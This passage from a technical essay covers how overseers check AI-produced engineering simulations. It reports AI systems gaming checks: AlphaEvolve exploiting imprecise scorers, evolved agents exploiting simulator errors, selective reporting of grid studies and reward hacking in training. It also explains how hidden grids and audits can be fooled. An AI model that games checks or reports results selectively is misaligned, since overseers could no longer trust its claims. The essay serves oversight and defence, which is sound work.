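where h is the element size as a fraction of the part. Elements of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 give 0.3%, 1.3% and 4.9% of the true displacement. If the claim is that the part moves less than some limit, all three runs may seem to pass comfortably. The recovery estimator doesn't help, because the gradient that it smooths is tiny and so is any change in it. The warning sign is that the result changes by 0.9 percentage points at the first refinement and by 3.6 at the second. Elements that treat pressure as a separate unknown usually avoid the problem.

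In wave simulations, small local errors add up over long distances. With ten grid points per wavelength, a standard second-order scheme makes the computed waves about 1.7% too short. This is hardly visible near the source, but after 29 wavelengths the computed wave is half a wavelength out of step, with a trough where the true wave has a crest. The residual in each cell is no larger there than near the source, so an estimator that adds up local residuals without the right stability constant misses the accumulated error.

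A grid study at the distant point reveals the error. If the true value there is 1, grids with 10, 20 and 40 points per wavelength give −1.00, 0.73 and 0.98. The observed order of 2.8 is too high for a second-order scheme, so the overseer can tell that the coarsest grid is useless. A study close to the source would not have shown this.

An unknown stability constant is most dangerous near resonance, where a small push at the right frequency produces a large response. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tests its method on the equation −u″ − κ²u = a with a periodic solution. A residual with frequency ω produces an error 1/(ω² − κ²) times as large. On an interval of length 1, the longest wave has ω = 2π, or about 6.283, so the factor is 0.96 for κ = 6.2 but 25 for κ = 6.28. An AI system that calibrated its estimator on the first problem and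 used it on the second would understate the error at this frequency by a factor of 26, even though κ changed by only about 1%. The overseer can check for this by comparing the κ in the input with the system's natural frequencies.

### Why refining a learned simulator may not help

AI systems can also replace the solver with a neural network. A neural operator is a network that takes a function, such as a load or a starting state, and returns an approximate solution. It usually learns from examples that an ordinary solver has computed. Once trained, it can give answers on many different grids with very little computation, so a system could submit results from five grids within seconds. These results may converge well and still be wrong, because the error has two parts:

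output − exact = (output − fine-grid limit) + (fine-grid limit − exact)

A trained network's error has two parts. The first is the difference between its output on a given grid and its fine-grid limit, which is what the same network would return on an infinitely fine grid. The second is the difference between that limit and the true solution. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) calls it discretization convergence when the first part vanishes as the grid is refined. The second part depends on the training, and refining the grid doesn't change it. A grid convergence index would estimate only the first part.

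Discretization error and the error in the learned relationship can move in opposite directions when someone refits the model on each grid. *Unified Operator Framework for Functional and Multivariate Regression* (2026) reports an experiment in which a statistical model learns to predict a number from a curve. Going from 10 to 320 points per curve reduced the discretization error from 0.047 to 0.0000032, at the expected second order, but the error in the learned relationship rose from 0.028 to 0.065. The overall prediction error hardly changed, and only more training data would have reduced it.

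Developers have often reported that neural operators stay accurate on grids finer than any they trained on, an ability they call zero-shot super-resolution. In *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, Subedi and Tewari (2026) tested this on two problems chosen to be difficult. They trained Fourier neural operators, a common type that represents functions as sums of waves, on 128-point grids and then used them on finer ones.

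| Grid points | Error, random signs | Error, flow with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (training grid) | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 256 | 96% | 16.1% |
| 512 | 123% | 20.5% |

In the first problem, the correct output has a random sign at each grid point. The training data show the signs at the 128 points but contain no information about the points between them. Subedi and Tewari prove that no learning method can succeed in such a case, however many examples it is trained on. The second problem uses the shock equation from the earlier example, and the errors were worst near the shocks.

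They also show when super-resolution can work. If both the true and the predicted solutions are smooth enough, then on evenly spaced grids

error on the fine grid ≤ 2·(error on the training grid) + 8·c²·d^α·N^(−2α)

Here the errors are mean squared errors, N is the number of training points in each direction, d is the number of dimensions, and c and α describe the smoothness. The number of points on the fine grid doesn't appear, so an overseer should ask about the grid used in training, and a longer series of test grids can't replace it.

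Failures also occur on ordinary benchmarks. *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the error of Fourier neural operators varied with the test grid by a factor of 2 for a one-dimensional shock problem and 10 for the Navier–Stokes equations. One reason is aliasing, in which a fast wave looks like a slow one because the grid has too few points. On 16 points, for example, a wave with 14 cycles looks exactly like one with 2. But the errors also appeared when the researchers filtered out the fast waves and changed only the number of points.

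When the networks failed in this way, they added high-frequency waves that the true solution did not contain, and some of the predicted fields showed stripes. An overseer can look for these waves by splitting the output into its frequencies. Adding the physical equations to the training objective did not fix the problem and usually made the predictions worse. Training on a mixture of grids helped a great deal, even when most of the examples came from coarser grids, which take less computation.

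Testing only a few coarse grids can also mislead. In *Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* (2026), the discretization error for slowly varying inputs fell steadily as the grid became finer. For rapidly varying inputs, the error stayed roughly flat across several coarse grids and fell only once the grid was fine enough to resolve the oscillations. An overseer who tested only those coarse grids might wrongly conclude that further refinement would not reduce the error.

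A neural operator that learns from equations instead of solved examples still depends on its training grid. *Preconditioned Physics-Informed Neural Operator Training* (2026) describes an operator trained on a grid of 65 × 65 points. The training grid limits how low the error can go, whatever grid the user chooses later. Training on a solver's results from the same grid has the same limit and adds the solver's own discretization error.

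### What residual bounds do for neural solvers

An overseer can avoid these problems by ignoring how the network produced its answer and putting that answer back into the equations. The amount by which the answer fails to satisfy them is called the residual, and many networks, known as physics-informed networks, already train by reducing it. But training measures the residual only at a finite set of points, so an answer can appear to satisfy the equations perfectly at all of those points and still violate them elsewhere.

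The hanging rod shows how badly this can fail. Its equation is −u″ = 1, and its greatest displacement is 0.125. Suppose a network returns the solution of

−u″ = 2 − cos(16πx)

The cosine is 1 at every multiple of 1/8, so the right-hand side is 1 and the residual is zero at all nine of those points. The residual rises to 2 between them. The displacement in the middle is 0.25, twice the correct value. Hsiang and colleagues use the same kind of wave to show that a check at grid points can miss a change in a network's input that shifts the output everywhere.

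The method uses interval arithmetic to bound the residual at every point of the domain. For the rod, multiplying a residual of at most 2 by the stability constant of 1/8 gives an error of at most 0.25. The true error is about 0.125, so the bound is loose but valid, and it gives a clear warning. The method also works for networks that ordinary verification can check only on a fixed grid.

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) stresses that inferring the error from the residual also requires solutions that are regular enough. Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) make this inference for two broad classes of problems, including steady and time-dependent heat conduction, in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*. They embed a part with a complicated shape in a simpler shape, where a fast solver can turn the residual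 into upper and lower bounds on the error. The method doesn't depend on the network's design and also works for approximations that don't come from neural networks.

Other guarantees cover less than they first appear to. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives error intervals at individual points, but mostly for the distance between the network's answer and the finite-element solution on the same mesh. The total error also includes the discretization error, which the paper bounds for one class of one-dimensional problems.

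A lower limit on the error lets an overseer reject a result with certainty. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, derive upper and lower limits for ordinary differential equations. For y′ = y, suppose the network's starting value is off by 0.01 and its residual never exceeds 0.001. At t = 1, the starting error has grown to 0.0272, and the residual can have raised or lowered it by at most 0.0017. The error is therefore between 0.0255 and 0.0289.

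If the network matches the starting value exactly, as some designs ensure, the lower limit is zero, so the overseer cannot use it to reject the result. The upper limit still holds, though it can grow exponentially with time. For nonlinear equations, both limits hold only if the exact and computed solutions stay within a region where the growth rates are known.

Hsiang and colleagues also applied their method to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters and certified the highest temperature the model predicts anywhere in a region. The certificate rules out a hotter prediction between grid points, but it does not bound the temperature of the real atmosphere.

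## Can a system satisfy the checks without being right?

When an honest engineer uses a misleading grid, it is by accident, and the error is about as likely to hurt a claim as to help it. This changes when claims are selected for passing the checks. An AI system may search through thousands of designs and submit the one with the best computed score, or its developers may train it to produce claims that people accept. Both processes keep errors that help a claim and filter out those that hurt it, and neither requires an intent to deceive.

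Suppose a system simulates 100 brackets that all have a true peak stress of 255 MPa, just above the 250 MPa limit. Suppose also that the grid errors are normally distributed across the designs, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 MPa. A band of ±20 MPa then contains the true stress for about 95% of the designs. But the system submits the design with the lowest computed stress, which will typically be about 230 MPa. The band around that value only just reaches 250 MPa, and the chance that it misses the true stress is about 90%. The band would have to be ±33 MPa to contain the true stress of the submitted design 95% of the time, and the overseer could know this only if the system disclosed how many designs it had tried.

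A longer search doesn't help. *An unfitted HDG discretization for a model problem in shape optimization* (2025) splits the error of a computed optimum into one part from the unfinished search and another from the discretization. Searching longer reduces only the first part and can increase the second, as in the bracket example.

### Designs that exploit the grid

Structural engineers met this problem decades ago. In topology optimization, a program divides a region into small elements and selects which to fill with material, so that the part is as stiff as possible for its weight. The results often contained checkerboard patches, with solid squares touching only at their corners. In 1995, Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund traced these patches to the usual four-node elements, which make a checkerboard look much stiffer than it is.

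The same thing happens with heat, where the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose the black squares are metal with a conductivity of 1, the white squares conduct nothing, and each square is one element. At every corner, two metal squares meet diagonally. If the temperature falls evenly from left to right, one metal square brings as much heat to the corner as the other takes away, so this temperature pattern satisfies the discrete equations. The computed conductivity is then the plain average, 0.5, which is the highest value possible for any layout that is half metal. But real squares that touch only at points let no heat through, so the exact value is 0.

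A grid convergence study can miss this if the optimizer runs again on each finer grid, because it can produce a finer checkerboard each time. The computed conductivity is then 0.5 on every grid, and the grid convergence index is zero. If the overseer keeps the submitted design and splits each square into four elements, the value drops to 0.31 and keeps falling on finer grids. An overseer should therefore refine the grid under the finished design rather than accept a series of separate optimizations.

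Engineers commonly prevent checkerboards by averaging the material over a distance larger than one element or by using elements with more nodes. Long, Loveday and Groenwold compared how stiff a checkerboard appears with different elements and integration schemes. An overseer could test a suspicious design the same way.

A related fault appears when a program moves the boundary of a part instead of filling elements. Discretization error can make a change of shape look like an improvement when it isn't. *First and Second Order Shape Optimization based on Restricted Mesh Deformations* (2018) avoids these false improvements by limiting how the grid deforms. It also cites an earlier fix that refines the grid where it most affects the quantity of interest.

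### Creatures that gained energy from numerical errors

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed simulated organisms by keeping the ones with the best scores. In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred creatures that swam through simulated water. Some reached impossible speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

His simulator used Euler's method, which moves everything in a straight line for one time step and then recomputes the forces. For a part that swings back and forth at ω radians per second without friction, each step of length Δt multiplies the energy by

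1 + (ω·Δt)²

although the true energy stays constant. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow swing at ω = 1 gains about 1% in a second, which nobody would notice. At ω = 20, the energy grows about 50-fold in the same time. Selection for speed favours whatever movement collects the most of this free energy. Halving the time step reduces the growth to about 7-fold, so a second run would have revealed the error, as would an energy balance. After Sims fixed this and other faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

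In a later case, the organisms influenced the discretization itself. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used a longer time step for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed those cells out with a strong force, which made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers fixed this by setting a minimum body size, increasing the damping at the ground and changing the rule for the time step.

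An AI system that commits only to "an adaptive time step" leaves the same loophole, because the step changes with the design. The overseer can close it by also setting a maximum step that doesn't depend on the design.

### AlphaEvolve and imprecise scores

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was a scorer that checked a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at a finite set of points.

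Their first problem was to find a function that overlaps strongly with every shifted copy of itself, for shifts between 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the overlap by numerical integration. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score. If such a function changes sharply between the points where the scorer evaluates it, the estimate can be far from the true integral.

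Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width. AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds in several similar problems under this restriction, which works because it removes the discretization error. If every step is 0.01 wide, the overlap changes linearly as the shift grows from one multiple of 0.01 to the next. The smallest overlap must therefore occur at one of 101 shifts, and the scorer can compute the overlap at each shift as a finite sum.

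Other problems needed different repairs. In the search for seven cylinders that all touch one another, the scorer had to measure the distances between their axes. The usual formula divides by a number that is nearly zero when two axes are almost parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. The researchers therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100. For polynomials that had to stay within limits on a circle, they scored candidates on a set of sample points during the search, then checked the winners on a denser set. In another problem, they weighed a fast scorer with ordinary rounding against a slower one that used exact fractions.

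The search was still useful despite these failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in 36. But people had to notice the impossible scores and repair the scorer. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the tasks left to the mathematician. A 3% error in a drag coefficient is harder to spot than an impossible score.

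### Selective reporting

A system can also choose which results to report after its runs have finished, even if every number it reports is genuine. Results from two grids can agree because errors cancel, and a system that looks through many pairs of grids will eventually find a pair that agrees for this reason. For the ship hull that Xing and Stern studied, the choice of grids alone changed the uncertainty more than a hundredfold.

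In a fluctuating flow, the system has even more freedom because it can choose when the start-up phase ends and how long to average. If each of three runs has four defensible time windows, the system can assemble 4³ = 64 grid studies from the same data. Some of them will probably show a plausible observed order and a narrow error band by chance.

A grid convergence check can mislead when it is applied to the wrong quantity. The total force at the bracket's bolted face balances the load on every grid, so its grid convergence index is zero even with 4 mm blocks. The peak stress on that grid is about 60 MPa below its extrapolated value. A system could report that "the solution is grid-independent" based on the force, even though its claim depends on the stress.

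Nobody seems to have measured how often AI systems select their grid studies in this way. The closest evidence comes from the coding agent that drew favourable verdicts far more often when told to confirm a hypothesis.

### Remedies and their limits

| Weakness | Remedy | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| The system picks grids, windows or quantities after seeing the results | Commitment before the run | The system may have made private trial runs first |
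| The design suits one particular grid | The overseer chooses the refinement | Errors that don't shrink on any grid |
| The best of many tries owes its score to luck | A finer grid kept back | Repeated attempts on the same hidden grid |
| The scheme itself favours the design | An independent discretization | Two schemes that share an assumption |
| The estimate depends on data from the system | A bound that holds for any data | Equations without a usable bound |

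A commitment, hashed or not, only proves that the system chose its grids before a certain time. If the system can run simulations unobserved, it can try all 64 combinations before committing to the best one. The overseer therefore has to control the computer, see a complete log, or choose something the system couldn't have prepared for.

The refinement is the easiest thing for the overseer to choose, and the new grid points should not just repeat the old ones. The neural network that satisfied the rod's equation at every multiple of 1/8 would pass another check at those points, but a check at multiples of 1/13 would expose it. Choosing the refinement can't help with errors that refinement doesn't remove, like that of the polygonal plate.

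Reported results can be tested by withholding a finer grid and comparing its result with the value they predict. In the bracket example, the finest result was altered from 244 MPa to 236. The three reported stresses, 212, 231 and 236 MPa, predict about 237 MPa on blocks of 0.5 mm, whereas the genuine series predicts about 253. One extra run at that size would distinguish the two series. It would also guard against results that a search selected because their errors happened to be favorable, as long as the error on the hidden grid is unrelated to those errors.

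A hidden grid gives less protection the more it is used. If the overseer reports the hidden result after every failed attempt and allows 100 more attempts, the system can use those results to search for a claim that passes on the hidden grid too. The overseer should limit the attempts, reveal only whether the claim passed, and change the grid from time to time.

Hidden tests also fail if they are recognisable. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to remove every mutant that replicated faster than its parent by measuring each one in a separate test environment. The test inputs were always the same, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they met those inputs. Ofria then randomized the inputs, but this helped only partly. Some organisms performed the tasks that sped up replication only part of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. They report that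 he finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the organisms' actual environment. The equivalent for simulations is to check the runs that support the claim, not only special test runs.

An independent discretization exposes errors specific to one scheme. Three programs from different companies would all give the checkerboard a conductivity of 0.5 if they used the same four-node elements, so the overseer has to ask which method each program uses, not just which company made it. Even very different methods can share a simplified geometry or a common library.

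Selection doesn't weaken guaranteed bounds. If a system computes valid bounds for 100 designs, all 100 hold, including the one for the design it submits. A flux bound also stays valid whoever supplied the flux. Georgiev and colleagues used the same principle to search for the solid of largest volume that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They divided the solid into cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way, so any imprecision reduced the score. Their best solid has a volume of at least 1.81, and they think the actual volume is about 1.84. The better of two earlier candidates has an estimated volume of 1.77.

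Without a strict bound on the numerical error, an overseer can still score claims so that this error counts against them, for instance by comparing the upper end of the error band with the limit. But the band is only an estimate. And once the numerical error is under control, selection can still favor claims that pass because of errors in the assumed load or stiffness, which no numerical bound covers.

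### Error estimates as a training reward

Developers may also want to use these checks during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the score often shows only whether a test passed. Numerical error gives a finer signal, because two solvers that both run can differ in accuracy by orders of magnitude.

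Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write solvers for eight families of equations. The reward is the product of three factors. The first is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The second is exp(−E/0.05), where E is the relative error against a hidden reference solution, so an error of 1% gives 0.82 and 0.1% gives 0.98. The third compares the solver's residual with the reference's, and a residual smaller than the reference's does not raise the reward further.

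They tested the second factor, accuracy, separately on the 7-billion-parameter model. When the model was rewarded only for code that ran, 58% of single attempts solved test cases from the training families to within 1%. Adding the accuracy factor raised this to 71%. On ten equations absent from training, the share rose from 3% to 10%. This is direct evidence that using numerical error in the reward can train a model to write better solvers, at least on simple geometries.

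The work by Cai and colleagues is weaker evidence for training on error estimates, because they had reference solutions, which an overseer of a new simulation usually lacks. For a wave that travels at constant speed, a solution that is zero everywhere satisfies the differential equation perfectly and violates only the starting condition. A reward for a small residual inside the domain would therefore give it the maximum score. Cai and colleagues' formula also uses the distance from the reference, which is 100% for this solution, so the second factor in their product falls to about 2·10⁻⁹.

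A reference solution contains discretization error too, so comparing against it can favor programs that share that error. For flow through porous ground, the best programs from the 7-billion-parameter model typically differed from the reference by about 4·10⁻¹⁵. That is too small to be the distance from the exact solution on grids with only 32 or 48 points per side, so the programs and the reference must have solved practically the same discrete equations. If a reference is off by 2%, a copy of its scheme gets an accuracy factor of 1, while the exact solution gets only 0.67. Developers can reduce this bias by using much finer references or manufactured problems with known exact solutions.

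Rewarding a narrow error band would be worse. Suppose one solver is off by 1% and has a grid convergence index of 1.25%. A second solver adds a fixed amount of artificial smearing, so its results are off by 10% but hardly change between grids, and its index is 0.1%. The second solver would earn the higher reward despite its larger error. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model on such an index, so nobody knows how quickly a model would learn to exploit it.

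On problems with known answers, a better reward would penalise both wide bands and misses. Statisticians score a 95% interval by adding its width to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, so lower scores are better. In percentage points, the first solver scores 2.5 and the second about 396. A model can minimise its average score only by reporting bands that match its actual uncertainty. But developers can compute the score only where they know the answer, and a model may learn to be accurate on just those problems. Georgiev and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they used AlphaEvolve on a tiling problem. They scored its programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, and one program that was optimal on all of those performed inconsistently on other sizes.

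Giving partial credit for the steps of an argument has a similar weakness. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps of a mathematical solution because those steps earn partial credit. The paper's reward therefore gives a fixed value for the exact final answer and subtracts a penalty for repetition. By analogy, any reward a developer gives a model for including a convergence study should depend on the accuracy of the final result.

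Two further ideas come from outside numerical work. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats exploiting an imperfect simulator and exploiting an imperfect reward as the same problem. Its method repeatedly finds where the current model's behaviour exposes the largest errors and corrects the simulator or the reward there. For solvers, this would mean regularly recomputing the highest-scoring answers on much finer grids. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict exploitation before training starts. It samples a model's answers, sorts them into correct, exploiting and other, and uses patterns learned from a few earlier runs to simulate how training would change the proportions. A developer could use it to compare rewards for solvers, but an exploit that appears in none of the first samples would be hard to predict.

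## What does checking cost, and how much is enough?

Recomputing an answer on a much finer grid exposes many of the errors that a search or training process would otherwise favour, but it can take far more computing than the original answer. An overseer who receives many claims can't do this for all of them and must choose which checks to run on each one.

### What another grid costs

Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 8. In many flow programs the time step has to shrink in proportion, which doubles the number of steps, so the work grows by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. Refining by a ratio r therefore multiplies the work by r⁴, and coarsening by r divides it by r⁴. The table gives the extra computation as a percentage of the original run.

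| Refinement ratio | Two coarser runs | One finer run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6% | 1,600% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 506% |
| 1.3 | 47% | 286% |

At a refinement ratio of 2, the two coarser runs take little compute, and with the original run they give an observed order and an error band. But they only show how the result behaves on grids coarser than the one behind the claim. If the solution has a layer thinner than every grid spacing in the series, a finer run may be needed to reveal it.

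The exponent of 4 depends on the program. The bracket needs no time steps, so halving the spacing multiplies the work by 8 with an efficient solver. A direct solver, which eliminates the unknowns one after another, typically needs about 64 times the work. In the simple heat scheme, the largest stable time step shrinks with the square of the spacing, so the factor is 32. Memory use also grows. A run that fills 20 gigabytes needs about 160 after one halving and may no longer fit on the machine.

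With a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2, the finer run takes much less computation, but the error estimate is less reliable. In the earlier example of a second-order scheme, the exact answer is 10.00 and the fine grid gives 10.10. The coarser grids give 10.40 and 11.60 with a ratio of 2, and 10.169 and 10.286 with a ratio of 1.3. Suppose a slightly irregular grid shifts the middle result by 0.01, up or down. With a ratio of 2, the estimated error of the fine grid stays between 0.091 and 0.109, close to the true 0.10. With 1.3, it can be anywhere from 0.051 to 0.226. The two finer results then differ by only 0.069 instead of 0.30, so a shift of 0.01 changes that difference by a much larger proportion.

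Assuming an order of 2 instead of computing it narrows that last range to between 0.086 and 0.114, provided the assumption is right. *Estimating Discretization Error with Preset Orders of Accuracy and Fractional Refinement Ratios* (Lo, 2022) presents a method that sets the orders in advance and tests them. It fits three runs with two error terms, each proportional to a preset power of the grid spacing. If the powers are right, each term shrinks at the rate set by its power as the grid is refined further. Lo counts the grids as fine enough only when the second term is less than 1% of the first.

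Mild refinement also makes it harder to compare values at single points. When the spacing halves, every coarse grid point is also a fine grid point. At a ratio of 1.3, only one coarse point in ten coincides with a fine point in each direction, or one in a thousand in three dimensions. Lo interpolates the differences between the solutions to cover the remaining points, which reduced the uncertainty in tests on simple transport problems.

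The drawback of the larger ratio is that its coarsest grid has four times the original spacing and may lie far outside the asymptotic range. At a ratio of 1.3, the coarsest spacing is only 1.69 times the original. If the original grid barely resolves the solution, the grids made with the smaller ratio may be the only coarser ones that give usable results.

### What the other checks cost

Few measurements exist for the other checks, so most of the figures below come from counting operations. They are order-of-magnitude estimates and would differ between programs.

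| Check | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Residual of a steady solution | 0.2% of the run | Count, for a solver that took 500 iterations |
| Flux reconstruction | 27 seconds on one core | Count, for a million grid points with 43 unknowns each and a billion multiplications per second |
| One adjoint solve | 5% to 800% of the run | Count, depending on the problem and the grid |
| Interval arithmetic | 2 to 8 multiplications for each ordinary one | Count, for the final check only |
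| Independent program | 100% of the run, plus set-up | Count |
| Automated judge | 12% of total time on average | Measured by Yang |
| Manual check | 2–4 hours of expert time | Yang's estimate |

Evaluating a residual takes about as much work as one solver iteration, so it adds little work for a steady problem. But in a time-dependent simulation with a simple explicit scheme, computing each step also takes about one residual evaluation, so checking every step takes about as much work as repeating the run. Random replay reduces that work.

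The computing time for an adjoint solve varies most. The adjoint problem is linear, so if the original problem was nonlinear and took 20 linear solves, one more on the same grid adds about 5% to the computing time. The program then has to improve the adjoint solution by interpolation, because the unimproved solution can give an error estimate of zero, as it did for the rod. Solving the adjoint on a grid with half the spacing avoids this, but for a linear problem such as the bracket it takes about eight times as much computing time as the original run.

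In a nonlinear time-dependent problem, the adjoint runs backward in time and needs the states of the original run. For the flow with 8,388,608 cells and 1,048,576 steps, storing them all would take about 350 terabytes. Programs therefore save some states and recompute the rest, which adds computation. Each additional quantity of interest needs its own adjoint.

Interval arithmetic adds little computing when it only checks the finished solution. Most of the effort is the human work of writing the proof, and the one by Cadiot and colleagues is a hundred pages long.

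Setting up an independent program can also take longer than running it. Yang asked experts in a range of fields how long they take to get from a problem to a first validated result. Their answers ranged from one day to two weeks, with a median of three days, while Yang's AI system took between 4 and 45 minutes. The experts reported their own times without a common method, but even considerable error wouldn't close the gap. A second AI system could therefore make an independent program practical, as long as it doesn't repeat the first system's mistakes.

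The most direct measurement of checking time comes from Yang's Judge, the agent that screens simulations before and after they run. It took 12% of the total time on average, with a range of 3% to 28%, so it added about 14% on average, and at most 39%, to the time spent on the rest of the work. These figures cover the Judge's own checks and seem to exclude the redesigns that followed its rejections, which averaged 1.4 per task among the 58 tasks that ended without any objection. The Judge never repeated a simulation on a finer grid, so an overseer who wants an error estimate must also allow time for those extra runs.

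Yang estimates that a manual check takes 2–4 hours, based on reports from three researchers who reproduced part of the work. At that rate, checking 200 claims a week would take 400 to 800 hours, or 10 to 20 full-time engineers. Yang did not formally compare people with the Judge.

### The cost of rejecting sound work

False alarms are another drawback of checking. The Judge flagged the quality of 6 of the 64 results that turned out to be correct. Yang reports that consultation resolved five of these cases and that one remained a false positive. The Judge also rejected two problems that a clearer description would have fixed.

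At the same rate, an overseer who receives 180 sound claims a week would have to look into about 17 false alarms. If each took as long as a full manual check, they would take 34 to 68 hours of expert time a week, which is full-time work for one to two engineers.

Safety factors have a similar effect. Suppose a bracket has a computed peak stress of 240 MPa with an estimated error of 5 MPa. Multiplying the error by 1.25 puts the upper end of the band at about 246 MPa, below the limit of 250 MPa, but multiplying it by 3 puts it at 255 MPa. If the true stress is 245 MPa, the larger factor rejects a sound design. The engineer then has to run the simulation on a finer grid or make the bracket heavier than necessary.

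These costs can be put into one inequality. A check is worth making if

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·a·R

Here p is the probability that the claim is wrong, d is the probability that the check reveals the error, and L is the loss that revealing it would prevent. The cost of the check is c, the probability that it rejects a sound claim is a, and the cost of such a rejection is R.

Suppose the original run took 100 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour) at 5 cents each. The finer run at a ratio of 2 costs $80, and the two coarser runs together cost 33 cents. Ignoring false alarms for the moment, if a part's failure would cost $500, the finer run is worth making only if p·d is above 16%. If the loss would be $700 million, as with the Sleipner platform, p·d only has to be above about one in nine million.

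False alarms can easily cost more than the computing. If the coarser runs have a 5% chance of forcing a needless $200 redesign, that risk adds about $10 to the expected cost, 30 times the price of the runs. An overseer trying to save money should therefore look at the rejection rule before cutting computer time.

### Auditing 200 claims a week

Suppose an AI system submits 200 claims a week, each based on a simulation of 100 core-hours, so the simulations take 20,000 core-hours. Two coarser runs for every claim add about 1,330 core-hours. Finer runs for every claim would add 320,000, so the overseer picks ten claims at random and does finer runs only for those, which takes 16,000 core-hours.

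Now suppose that 20 of the 200 claims are wrong in a way that only the finer run shows. The chance that all ten audits miss them is

(180/200)·(179/199)· … ·(171/191) ≈ 0.34

In about one week in three, the overseer finds none of the wrong claims. On average, the ten audits catch one of the 20 wrong claims and miss the other 19. To bring the chance of finding none below 5%, the overseer would need 27 audits, which would take 43,200 core-hours, more than twice the computing used to produce all the claims.

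If the problem persists, the chance of missing every instance of it three weeks in a row is about 4%. Random audits are therefore a reasonable way to discover a recurring fault in a system, but a poor way to remove individual wrong claims.

A smaller refinement may make better use of the same budget. At a refinement ratio of 1.3, a finer run takes 286 core-hours, so 16,000 core-hours cover 56 audits instead of ten. If these audits revealed errors as reliably as audits with the larger refinement, the overseer would miss all 20 wrong claims in only about one week in a thousand. Mild refinement will miss some errors, though. For example, if a layer is 0.3 mm thick, refining the grid spacing from 1 mm to 0.77 mm may show nothing. But even if the milder runs reveal only half of the errors in the claims they check, the overseer misses all the wrong claims in only about one week in twenty. The two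 strategies are equally likely to catch at least one wrong claim when the milder runs reveal just under one error in five.

Nobody seems to have measured what proportion of the errors found at a grid refinement ratio of 2 are already visible at 1.3 in AI-written simulations. An overseer could estimate it by running both refinements on a few dozen claims.

Auditors can choose some claims by their margin instead of at random. A claim with a margin of 3% needs an audit more than one with a margin of 60%, because a smaller numerical error could overturn it. Auditors should still choose some claims at random, because a system that can predict which claims won't be audited may learn to be careless with them.

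### Rules that apply to every paper

Journals have mostly set one rule for everybody on how much checking is enough. The Journal of Fluids Engineering rejects any numerical paper that fails to address truncation error and accuracy. It accepts that a thorough study may take great effort and that many practical calculations will still use a single grid, but says single-grid calculations don't belong in an archival journal. To reduce the burden, it promises that reviewers won't challenge the grid convergence index as a method. Authors who prefer another method have to defend it.

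AIAA likewise refuses papers that don't adequately address accuracy, but lets its editors decide how to apply that policy. It asks authors to quantify the errors from grid, time step and iteration separately. For the grid, it also accepts a less precise approach, showing how much the important results change over several grids.

A uniform rule suits a journal because nobody knows who will later rely on a paper. A company or public authority usually knows which decision depends on a simulation, so it can match the amount of checking to that decision.

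### How standards tie the effort to the consequences

The engineering society ASME formed its first committee on verification and validation in 2001 and approved its first guide, for solid mechanics, in 2006, according to *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020). Two later ASME standards, V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer and V&V 40 for medical devices, are directly relevant to how much checking is enough.

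V&V 20 compares the simulation with a measurement and combines three uncertainties:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_data²)

The validation uncertainty, u_val, is the root-sum-square of the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the input values and the measurement. Comparing the simulation with the measurement can't resolve a modelling error much smaller than u_val. Suppose the inputs contribute 4% and the measurement 3%. If the numerical part is 1%, the total is 5.1%, and eliminating that part would only lower the total to 5.0%, so running another finer grid would waste money. If the numerical part is 5%, the total is 7.1%, and refinement is worth considering.

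NASA uses a matrix for decisions with different stakes, combining the consequence of a wrong decision with the simulation's influence on that decision. The agency developed its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which contains 43 requirements, partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident.

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
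|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
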